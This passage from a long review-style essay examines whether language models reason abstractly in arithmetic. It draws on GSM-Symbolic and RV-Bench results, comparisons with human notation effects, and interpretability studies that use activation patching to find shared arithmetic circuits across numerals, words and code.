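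The programs are the most informative because Python does the arithmetic. With the simpler program prompt, phi-2 solved 66.6% of the variants, up from 39.7%, and did slightly better on them than on the originals. So it could usually set up the right calculations with the new numbers. Its earlier drop of 20 points seems to have come largely from arithmetic errors, although phi-2 also left many answers empty with the original prompt, which may have contributed.

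The rerun left out OpenAI's models, the strongest in the original study, but they had shown little decline there. GPT-4o solved 95.0% of the original problems and 94.9% of the variants, and o1-mini solved 93.0% and 94.5%. The claim about numbers therefore holds mainly for small open models from 2024 and earlier, and part of those models' decline comes from the variants' larger numbers.

### New numbers in harder problems

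School problems may be too easy to reveal a weakness in strong models. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, used harder ones for a benchmark called RV-Bench. They wrote 230 short programs, each of which fills a problem with random numbers and calculates the answer. Half of the problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and half from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, whose problems they rewrote as mathematics questions. Each program produced five new versions. All 33 models did worse on these than on the originals:

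| Model | MATH, original (%) | MATH, new numbers (%) | LeetCode, original (%) | LeetCode, new numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6 | 67.7 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 46.4 | 33.0 | 27.1 |

If the models had seen the original MATH problems in training, memorised wording could explain why accuracy fell on MATH, but it cannot easily explain why accuracy also fell on LeetCode. The researchers chose LeetCode because models were unlikely to have seen its problems as mathematics questions. Its sample numbers are public, though, so the models could have seen those in training.

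The new numbers may also be harder, even though the researchers say they controlled the difficulty of the numbers and found no significant rise in calculation errors. In one MATH problem, a right triangle has shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26. A random version changes the shorter sides to 16 and 10, which makes the longest side √356, or about 18.87.

More than half of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from a few problems. It solved all 115 MATH originals and gave 43 wrong answers to the 575 new versions. At least 28 of those errors came from seven problems on which it got at most one of the five new versions right. This does not look like a general weakness with new numbers, which would have spread the errors more evenly. For these seven, DeepSeek-R1 may have memorised the original answers, the new numbers may be much harder, or the programs may calculate some answers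 incorrectly. Someone would have to inspect the problems to find out.

On the MATH problems, stronger models tended to lose less accuracy (r = −0.72). The LeetCode problems showed no clear trend (r = −0.14).

### The irrelevant clause

The largest accuracy drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a clause that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

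| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Ivanova and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly lower with the clause than on the original problems for all 25 models, so chance cannot explain these results. It is harder to tell whether the clauses are irrelevant. A reader might reasonably suppose that a problem mentions small kiwis for a reason, such as that Oliver throws them away.

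In March 2026, independent researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with added clauses, so they used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a clause for each of 1,000 variants, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as sharply as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On those 117 variants, accuracy fell by at most about two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

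The approved clauses included a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. The rejected ones included a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as worth two points instead of three. That clause plausibly changes the player's total, so a model that used it would not be reasoning badly.

The replication has several weaknesses:

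- With 117 problems, it could miss a real drop of about five points, though not one of 30.
- Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and approved about 36% of them. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 was poor (κ = 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But if κ refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, most of the disagreement came from GPT-5.5 being stricter, and the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 approved.
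- A language model may approve the clauses that language models find easy to ignore. The test would then have removed the cases most likely to expose a shared weakness.

Human judges would deal with the last problem, and a test on people, which neither study included, would show how often a careful reader subtracts the small kiwis.

Ambiguity also does not explain all the original failures. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291, and prices were 10% lower last year. The question is how much he should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the question is plainly about current prices.

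Worked examples did not fix this either. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution correctly ignored. If the models had failed only because they were unsure what the questioner wanted, these examples should have helped. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

These errors are the paper's best evidence of pattern matching because they are consistent. Models tended to multiply when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context, as one would expect if they had learned to associate the word with the operation. The replication suggests that this habit has little effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-4o when a clause is clearly irrelevant. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so ambiguous clauses probably caused much of its drop in accuracy there.

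### The authors' reply

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to Ivanova and colleagues. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their own test, they compare each model's 50 variant scores with its score on the original questions and find a significant difference for nearly every model.

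That test treats the original score as exact. For a model whose 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, a difference of about 0.9 points is enough to be statistically significant. Each original problem is worth one point, so one lucky answer could produce a significant result.

Their second argument is that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it again after the names are changed, and someone who does not should fail both times. On this view, a model's success should not be treated as a matter of chance. But they report that Gemma 2 9B fails some renamed versions of problems it had solved.

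This is a better question than whether average accuracy fell, because it concerns individual problems, as break and repair rates do. But the result shows only that Gemma 2 9B is not a perfect reasoner. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people also make occasional mistakes on such problems, but they did not measure how many. A solver that knows the right method but sometimes makes mistakes would also fail their test, and phi-2's results with Python suggest that at least one of their models was partly this kind of solver.

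*GSM-Symbolic* gives good evidence that many 2024 models were unreliable at school mathematics and readily used numbers they should have ignored. It does not show that they were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Changing the names, the only rewrite that kept the answer the same, had the smallest effect.

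## Does a drop in accuracy show that the skill is not abstract?

Phi-2's accuracy seems to have dropped on GSM-Symbolic's new numbers largely because of arithmetic errors rather than a wrong method. A drop after a change of notation may have a similarly narrow cause, so it matters which part of the solution went wrong.

### Four steps to a right answer

To solve a problem in an unfamiliar notation, a solver has to read the symbols, bind them to their roles, compute the result and write it down. Here are the four steps for ४७ + ३८, with an error that could occur at each:

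| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notation | ४७ is 47 and ३८ is 38 | Take ७ for 6 |
| Bind the symbols to roles | 47 and 38 are the two terms of a sum | Treat 38 as a number to subtract |
| Compute | 85 | Forget to carry and get 75 |
| Write the answer | ८५ | Write ८६ |

Binding, or keeping track of what each term stands for, is easy in a short sum but harder in a word problem. In the buoy problem with unrelated names, a solver could read every word correctly and still wrongly think "monument" means the height and "daybreak" means the radius.

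If a model's skill at addition is abstract, the computing step works equally well in every notation. The other steps may work less well in some notations, and every error in them lowers the score.

Suppose that a model adds correctly 98% of the time in ordinary digits. It also converts numbers between ordinary digits and a rare script, with 95% accuracy in each direction. A sum in the rare script needs three conversions, one for each operand and one for the answer. If binding never fails, an abstract skill predicts an accuracy of

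0.95³ × 0.98 ≈ 0.84.

Accuracy would fall from 98% to 84% with no change in the model's ability to add. In a test of 500 problems, chance could easily move the result by three points either way, so an observed 83% needs no further explanation. An observed 40% would need one, because conversion errors alone would lower accuracy that far only if the model converted just 74% of numbers correctly.

Multiplying the four rates assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which they may not be. For example, a model that always misreads ७ will make two errors on a problem with ७ in both operands, but it will get only one problem wrong. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of problems, accuracy would be 95%. If no two errors fell on the same problem, 5 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 17% of answers would be wrong and accuracy would be 83%. Errors at these rates therefore can't explain a score of 40%, however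 much they overlap.

The calculation also assumes that each step is as reliable within a sum as it is alone, which is more likely to be false. A model that converts single numbers well may make more mistakes when it also has to add them, especially if it can't write out the intermediate steps. A researcher can check this by having the model write down both converted numbers before adding them, then scoring only the sums for which it converted both correctly.

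The same calculation applies to Balinese numerals, which models converted correctly at least 97% of the time. If the models could write the script as well as they read it, an abstract skill would keep about 91% of its usual accuracy. However, the models often solved none of the sums.

### Steady accuracy without an abstract skill

A model can also do equally well in several notations without an abstract skill, for example by learning each notation separately. A solver could store all 8,100 two-digit sums in ordinary digits and another 8,100 in Devanagari. It would solve both 47 + 38 and ४७ + ३८, but it would have no entry for ४७ + 38. Covering every pairing of the 21 numeral sets in the study by Reddy and colleagues would take 441 tables with about 3.6 million sums, while a general adder would need only the values of 210 symbols.

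The toy lookup table with a symbol reader was stable for a different reason. It converted every problem into familiar digits and then retrieved a stored answer. The shortcut that ignores carries gives the same wrong answer in any notation.

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about stable errors. (This is a different group from the one that tested paraphrases.) The models wrote short Python programs to solve mathematics problems, and a computer ran them. Each problem had several variants with different numbers but the same method of solution, about six per problem for GSM8K. Because only the numbers change, the study tests whether a model applies the same method each time, not whether it can read a new notation.

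All six models did worse on the variants. On GSM8K they lost between 8 and 20 points, even though Python did the arithmetic. But about 8% of the GSM8K variants have a wrong answer key, so even a perfect solver would appear to lose about eight points. Zhou and colleagues report that removing the faulty items changed the gaps only modestly.

Some of the other errors came from rounding. Suppose a problem asks how many 12-seat minibuses a school needs for 48 pupils. A program that divides 48 by 12 gets the right answer, 4. With 50 pupils it returns 4.17, but the school needs five minibuses. The program always lacked a step to round up, but this didn't affect the original answer because 48 divides evenly by 12. Renaming the pupils or the minibuses would not have revealed the mistake.

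The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on correct programs for GSM8K problems. In one version of the training, typed variables such as "alice_books" replaced the names and numbers. The table shows the results of this version, after software rounded answers where necessary. The second row is all the problems that the model solved in the original minus those with at least one failed variant.

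| GSM8K result | Llama, before (%) | Llama, after (%) | Mistral, before (%) | Mistral, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on variants | 76 | 83 | 55 | 60 |
| Original and every variant right | 45 | 69 | 21 | 37 |
| Original and every variant wrong | 2 | 4 | 14 | 18 |

Zhou and colleagues call the outcome "consistency without correctness". They emphasise that the trained models failed more problems in every version, and that the gap between originals and variants barely narrowed when they scored answers without rounding. They read 20 of the consistent failures and found that some models had repeated the same error in every variant.

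Their counts also support a more favourable reading. The share of problems that Llama solved in every version rose by 24 points, while the share it failed in every version rose by about 2.5 points. Training made both success and failure more uniform across versions, but mostly success. The phrase describes a real possibility, but it fits only a small part of what happened.

The new consistency was also limited to programs. Among the problems that Llama solved in their original form, the number with at least one failed variant fell from 431 to 212 when it wrote programs, but only from 611 to 584 when it wrote ordinary reasoning. Llama showed no clear improvement on MATH problems either. Testing only with programs would have made the improvement look more general than it was.

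### Does converting to a familiar notation count?

A model that reasons in writing can read △■ + ●☆, use the key to write 47 + 38 = 85, and answer ☆▲. People often do the same. Someone adding XLVII and XXXVIII will probably rewrite them as 47 and 38, and nobody would conclude that this person can't add.

On one view, converting a problem into familiar notation is part of an abstract skill, so the solver doesn't have to calculate directly in the new symbols. Conversion also takes some understanding of what matters in the problem, because the solver has to preserve the relations between the symbols but not their shapes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as linking logical intermediate steps to reach a sound conclusion, and conversion qualifies as one of those steps.

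The opposing view is that the calculation itself never uses the new notation. The toy column adder, which handles only familiar digits, would pass the same test if someone gave it a translator. The translator would contain no knowledge of addition, so passing would show only that the solver could read the new symbols and already add in familiar ones. This kind of skill also depends on the model converting the notation when it needs to. GPT-3.5 added long numbers far more accurately after putting commas in them, but it inserted the commas only after seeing examples.

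The disagreement is partly about what "skill" means. Someone who relies on the model's answers cares about the whole process, so it is enough for them that the model reliably converts unfamiliar notation into familiar digits. But a correct answer after conversion is no better evidence of what the model has learned about addition than a correct answer to a problem written in familiar digits. Testing the model on longer numbers or other new cases would give better evidence of that.

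### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

People are also sensitive to how a problem is presented, sometimes very strongly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared the three-disc puzzle with versions that had the same possible positions and moves. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two of them, in which three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes. This is how the parts correspond:

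| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Move a disc to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |
| Only the top disc on a peg can move | If a monster has two globes, only the larger can move | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| A disc can't go on a smaller one | A globe can't go to a monster with a larger globe | A globe can't become the same size as a larger monster's globe |

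The original puzzle, with discs and pegs, was the easiest version and took people less than two minutes. The hardest version took roughly half an hour, about 16 times as long. Every version had the same number of possible positions and the same shortest solution, so the difference had to come from the presentation.

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed the difference in solving time to memory. A player with real discs can see which one is on top. In Monster Change, the player has to imagine a globe at its new size, remember that size and compare it with the other monsters' globes. When asked to judge whether single moves were legal, people took longer if they had to keep more objects and places in mind. These delays were too short to explain the whole difference, but the extra load also kept people from planning two moves together.

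The pattern of moves supports this explanation. People began with a long exploratory phase that left them, on average, no closer to the goal. Then they solved the puzzle in about a minute with nearly faultless moves. The exploratory phase was much longer in the harder versions, but Kotovsky and Kushmerick report that the final phase was almost identical in all of them. Once people had practised the rules enough to plan ahead, the presentation mattered little. This shows that people can struggle with a presentation for a long time and still plan fluently in it a few minutes later. It doesn't prove that they brought the same planning skill to every version, because they might have developed it while exploring.

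Another experiment changed the working conditions instead of the puzzle. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved Monster Change in half the time when they could move the objects on a screen instead of using pencil and paper. A display that shows the current state of the puzzle leaves less to remember, and a language model's written reasoning may help in a similar way.

These versions change more than the names. The monsters correspond to pegs in one version and to discs in the other, so a player has to assign unfamiliar roles to familiar-looking objects. Changing only the names seems to matter much less. In experiments from the 1970s, people took about as long to get elves and men across a river as to get missionaries and cannibals across under the same rules.

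### Spacing in algebra

The Tower of Hanoi results mostly concern time. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, found a large effect on accuracy, from a change as small as the spaces in an equation. They showed university students equations and asked whether the two sides were always equal. Everyone had a reminder that multiplication comes before addition. The same equation could appear with two layouts:

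- Spacing that supports the rule: h + q×t + n = h + t×q + n
- Spacing that conflicts with it: h+q × t+n = h+t × q+n

Both are true. But a student who groups terms by the spacing in the second layout will read the left side as (h + q) × (t + n) and the right side as (h + t) × (q + n), which are generally not equal.

For half of the equations, the order of operations made no difference to the answer. For example, h + q×t + n = n + t×q + h is true even if a student adds before multiplying. These equations served as a control. If odd spacing merely distracted students or made the symbols hard to read, it should have caused errors on these equations too.

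| Does the order of operations matter? | Supportive spacing (%) | Conflicting spacing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93.7 | about 55 |
| No | 94.8 | about 93 |

Conflicting spacing lowered accuracy by 38.7 points when the order of operations mattered and by only 2 points when it didn't. On the affected equations, students did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 44 students in the analysis, 43 did better with supportive spacing. Landy and Goldstone had excluded seven students who scored below 60% with neutral spacing, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain the result.

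Each student judged 240 test equations and learned after each answer whether it was right. By the end, the effect had shrunk but was still 14 points. The students knew they should ignore the spacing, and some noticed that they had failed to.

In three more experiments, Landy and Goldstone changed the grouping by putting some terms inside oval regions, making some terms look alike, or using letters that are neighbours in the alphabet. Each change had an effect in the expected direction, though the last two effects were much smaller. With neighbouring letters, 36 students did better when the letters supported the multiplication, 14 did worse and 15 did equally well. So the choice of variable names can slightly affect how people group an expression.

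Landy and Goldstone suggest that the visual system groups the symbols in an equation and that people reason with those groups, looking at individual symbols only when they need to, rather than first turning the equation into a string of abstract symbols and then applying rules to it. One could instead say that these students have an abstract rule and sometimes fail to apply it. But if Landy and Goldstone are right, human algebra is partly tied to its notation, and it's a poor example of the purely abstract skill that researchers sometimes expect of models.

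### One number code or several?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about arithmetic. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, defends a model that he had proposed with two colleagues in 1985. It has separate systems for understanding numbers, calculating and producing answers, and the systems communicate in a single abstract code. The digits 5030, for example, become

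{5} × 10³, {3} × 10¹.

The words "five thousand thirty" are converted into the same code as the digits 5030. Calculation then works on that code, so it can't depend on whether the problem was written in digits or words.

This is close to the four-step split. McCloskey also separates recognising individual words from using their order. To understand "six hundred forty", a person has to recognise "six" and work out that it counts hundreds, which is a case of binding.

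Part of the evidence comes from people with brain damage who have lost one ability and kept others. Campbell and Clark (1988), in *An Encoding-Complex View of Cognitive Number Processing*, discuss HY, a patient whom McCloskey, Sokol and Goodman studied in 1986. HY read about 5,000 numbers aloud and got 7.1% of the number words wrong, for example by saying "nineteen" for 17. Yet he was right 99% of the time when he checked arithmetic without having to name the numbers, and he made no errors when he compared the sizes of numbers written in digits. A test with only spoken answers would have underestimated his arithmetic. McCloskey's group concluded that HY understood the numbers and had trouble only finding the words for them.

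Campbell and Clark looked more closely at his mistakes. If HY's speech system received only an abstract quantity, the shapes of the digits should no longer have mattered by the time he chose a word. But he was more likely to confuse numbers whose digits looked alike. He also tended to replace odd numbers with odd ones and even numbers with even ones:

| Kind of number word | Errors that stayed odd or even (%) | Expected if errors were evenly spread (%) |
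|---|---|---|
| One to nine | 59 | 44 |
| Ten to nineteen | 71 | 44 |
| Twenty, thirty and so on, by first digit | 60 | 43 |

For the words one to nine, three factors together accounted for 49% of the variation in how often HY made each possible error: how similar the digits look, how close they are in size, and whether they are both odd or both even. Visual similarity accounted for 23 of those 49 percentage points.

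Campbell and Clark therefore proposed that people have no central abstract code. In their account, a number activates a network of specific codes for its written form, its sound and its relations to other numbers, and calculation can use any of them. They point out that HY compared numbers perfectly when they were written as digits but had trouble when they were written as words. They also cite Japanese patients who had learned their multiplication tables as spoken rhymes. After brain damage, these patients largely failed to relearn the tables by listening and speaking, but succeeded with written problems and answers.

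Both accounts can explain part of HY's behaviour. His good arithmetic fits separate systems, but the effect of the digits' shapes is hard to explain if only an abstract code connects those systems. Campbell and Clark concede that McCloskey's group could add direct links between reading and speaking to their model, though this would weaken the idea of separate systems. Evidence from one patient can't settle how most people calculate. More than 20 years later, Campbell and Metcalfe (2009), in *Numerical abstractness and elementary arithmetic*, were still investigating the question by comparing problems such as 4 + 5 with the same problems written in words.

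The dispute also weakens the case for the four-step split, which treats reading, computing and writing as separate steps with separate error rates. If Campbell and Clark are right about people, how someone reads a number can affect how they calculate with it, and a deficit may appear only with a certain combination of notation and task. The same could be true of a language model. Campbell and Clark's remedy was to test every input format with every output format on each task. For a model, this would mean giving it sums in Balinese numerals and asking for answers in ordinary digits, and the reverse.

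### How much do the human cases excuse?

People are also sensitive to notation, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model's skill is not abstract. Otherwise, we would have to conclude that the students in Landy and Goldstone's experiment had no general grasp of the order of operations. But some of a model's failures may still show that it lacks an abstract skill.

The size of the drop matters. Scrambled spelling lowered people's accuracy on linguistics problems by about six points. On the simplest letter puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabet became stranger, while GPT-3's and GPT-4's fell sharply. None of these human studies found people who could read a notation almost perfectly but solve no problems in it. If a model did this, its failure would need a different explanation, unless it had only failed to write its answers correctly.

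It also matters which problems the rewrite affects. Landy and Goldstone found that spacing caused errors almost exclusively where it suggested a wrong grouping, so they could identify the step that went wrong. They would have learned much less from a general drop across all problems. The closest equivalent finding for models is that misleading names in code pulled predictions towards what those names suggested.

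Finally, people and language models can show a similar effect for different reasons. People's trouble with the monsters seems to come from limited working memory. A language model has the whole prompt available and may fail because it has rarely seen the symbols in training. If both lose 20 points on the same rewrite, this doesn't show that they have the same underlying skill.

### Having an ability and showing it

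A person who can multiply may still make a mistake when tired or in a hurry. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. The terms come from Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s.

McCloskey describes a patient, studied by Elizabeth Warrington, who shows why the distinction is useful. DRC, a physician who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, was much slower than other people at sums as simple as 5 + 7, and somewhat less accurate. But he could explain what addition was, and he did well with unlimited time because he could find 8 + 4 by counting up from 8. Researchers who gave him only a timed test might have concluded that he could no longer add, while an untimed test alone would not have revealed that he had lost much of his memory for basic sums.

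If researchers can dismiss every failure as a lapse in performance, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. So they need independent evidence of whatever they think caused the failure. For example, if they attribute a drop in accuracy to misread digits, they should measure how often the model misreads digits and check whether it happens often enough to explain the drop.

Researchers can also remove the obstacle and see whether the model then succeeds, as long as the help doesn't supply the missing skill. A key to unfamiliar digits doesn't supply it, but the opening of an expert's solution might. A correct answer can also be misleading, since a model can produce one by luck or from memory without having the skill being tested.

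Even with good controls, it seems more accurate to treat abstraction as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question. A model could add well in ten scripts and badly in an eleventh, or add equally well in all of them but need three times as many tokens for the rare ones. The worked example suggests measuring the degree by dividing the model's accuracy by the accuracy expected if its skill were abstract. If the expected accuracy is 84%, a model that scores 83% retains about 99% of it, and a model that scores 40% retains about 48%.

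That 48% could come from a single adding procedure that becomes unreliable with unfamiliar symbols, or from a collection of narrower rules, about half of which happen to work in the new script. The two would be hard to tell apart using only overall accuracy, which is one reason researchers also look for shared circuits inside the models.

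## Do models use the same internal computation in every notation?

Anyone with a copy of an open model can look for shared circuits by recording the numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer, changing some of them, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### How researchers find the parts that matter

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. For any input, each neuron has a numerical value called its activation.

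A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a particular computation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* located one for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", which it completes with 158.
2. Run it on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the activity of every component.
3. Run the first problem again, but give one component its recorded activity from the second.
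4. Check whether 158 has become less likely and 38 more likely.

If the answer doesn't change, the component probably doesn't matter for this problem. If the answer moves towards 38, the component carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for each component over many problems ranks the components by importance.

Researchers can also remove components, by setting their activity to zero or to its average over many problems. Removing everything outside a proposed circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and removing the circuit itself tests whether the model needs it. The usual score for sufficiency is

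faithfulness = (C − N) / (F − N),

where each letter measures how strongly the model favours the right answer: F with the full model, C with only the circuit working normally and N with nothing working normally. The circuit in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score.

Patching every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each neuron, it multiplies the difference in activation between the two problems by the slope of the model's preference with respect to that activation. If the activation differs by 0.7 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.35. This is an approximation because the slope may change between the two activation values, so careful researchers check it with real patching.

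### Why overlap does not prove a shared computation

A model may activate the same neurons for 47 + 38 and "forty-seven plus thirty-eight" without using the same computation for both. Some of those neurons may respond to any question that calls for a number. Others may do different jobs in the two cases, since a single neuron often has several unrelated functions.

Even near-complete overlap between circuits can be misleading. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically located circuit that included at least 90% of the components in one researchers had worked out by hand. Its faithfulness was 0%, presumably because something essential was missing. On another task, a circuit that also met the 90% threshold had a faithfulness of 51%.

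Two different methods can also share their last steps. One solver may remember that 47 + 38 is 85 and another may calculate it, but both have to write "85", so the same neurons could produce the answer in both. To show that two notations share a computation, researchers therefore need to know what the shared components do and what happens when they intervene on those components.

### Partial rules and separate digits

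*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found that individual neurons follow simple numerical rules. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. No single rule determines an answer such as 158, but many neurons that each make it slightly more likely can together produce it.

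An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they contributed less to the right answer.

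The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, so they could have missed a more systematic organisation. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found some evidence of one. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, then transferred one group's activity between problems:

| | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 347 + 231 | 578 |
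| Second problem | 261 + 512 | 773 |
| First problem, with units activity from the second | 347 + 231 | 573 |

In Llama 3 8B, which reads and writes 347 as a single token, the intervention produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the units, where only the last digit should change, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates fell to 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups of neurons were largely distinct, but together they contained about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

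Carrying seems to happen separately from computing the units digit. When Baeumel and colleagues transferred the units-digit activity from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the answer whose probability rose most was 572, which has the transferred units digit but lacks the carry that would make it 582. A separate and less reliable carry mechanism would fit the carry errors that models make in long additions.

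The two accounts may describe the same neurons. In a small exploratory check of individual neurons, Baeumel and colleagues found a rule for even results in the units group and a rule for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Each rule was in the group for the digit it concerns.

### Earlier signs of sharing

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared notations by having GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. One prompt listed three people's birth months as February, March and April, and the model had to supply the next person's.

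The three tasks shared several components. One attention head detected neighbouring members of a sequence, a later head focused on the most recent member, and a block of neurons in the tenth layer seemed to produce the next one. Removing the later head lowered performance by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. The shared components seem to represent order in general, since April is not another way to write 4. But finding the next item is much simpler than adding two numbers.

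*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the middle layers of language models represent an arithmetic expression similarly whether it is written in numerals or in English words. When a model read an incomplete equation in numerals, its internal state was also close to the English word for the missing number. Models may therefore convert both notations into a similar form, but this doesn't show that the same components then do the calculation.

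### Symbols, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the neurons behind the "bag of heuristics" also work in other formats. They gave three small Llama 3 models the same calculations written as symbolic expressions, word problems and Python code. Every answer was a whole number below 1,000, which these models write as a single token.

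The format made a large difference to multiplication. This table shows the percentage of 2,520 multiplications that each model solved:

| Model | Symbols | Word problem | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 49.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 96.9 |

Naganna and colleagues used attribution patching to find candidate neurons in the later layers, then ranked them by actual patching. They did this separately for each format, using only problems the model had solved. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons appeared in the circuits for all three formats. If each circuit contained the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, the shared neurons made up about a quarter of each circuit. Randomly chosen circuits of that size would share fewer than one neuron on average.

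They then kept only the shared neurons in the late layers and replaced the others with their average activations. Addition and subtraction came close to full performance with 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. When they removed only the shared neurons, performance fell quickly, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results apply only to the late stages of the calculation.

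To study failures, the researchers took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. For failures with symbols, this repaired the following shares of wrong answers:

| Operation | Activity from code | Activity from word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
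| Multiplication | 80% to 85% | 80% to 85% |
| Division | Variable | About 90% |

Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the copied activity may already contain the answer. In all three formats, a simple classifier could usually read the answer from Llama 3 8B's internal state by layer 19, and the researchers copied activity from layer 16 onwards. The shared neurons also respond mainly to features of the result. For addition with symbols, about 79% of the rules that the researchers matched to these neurons are about the result. If their activity already promotes 85 in the successful run, copying it could produce 85 in the failed run, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

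Copying activity from a different problem would help settle this. If activity from 50 + 20 changed the answer to 70, the neurons would be representing the answer itself. Naganna and colleagues included such a control, but their discussion of the results covers only the control with random neurons. The transfer does show that the late layers represent a result in much the same way in all three formats, since the rest of the network can use a result from code to complete a symbolic sum.

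### Predicting success with number words

In those three formats, the output was always a number in digits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared formats that differ more. They tested 13 base models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters, no instruction tuning) on 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Each prompt began with one solved example in the same format.

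The researchers located a circuit by comparing each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They used attribution patching to find the neurons that made the model favor the answer it gave to the original problem. They included the model's wrong answers because relying on correct answers could lead them to a circuit that the model should use but doesn't. The reference circuit was the top 1% of neurons for numerals.

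In the table, overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The last column gives the correlation between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models.

| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4 | | |
| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
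| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

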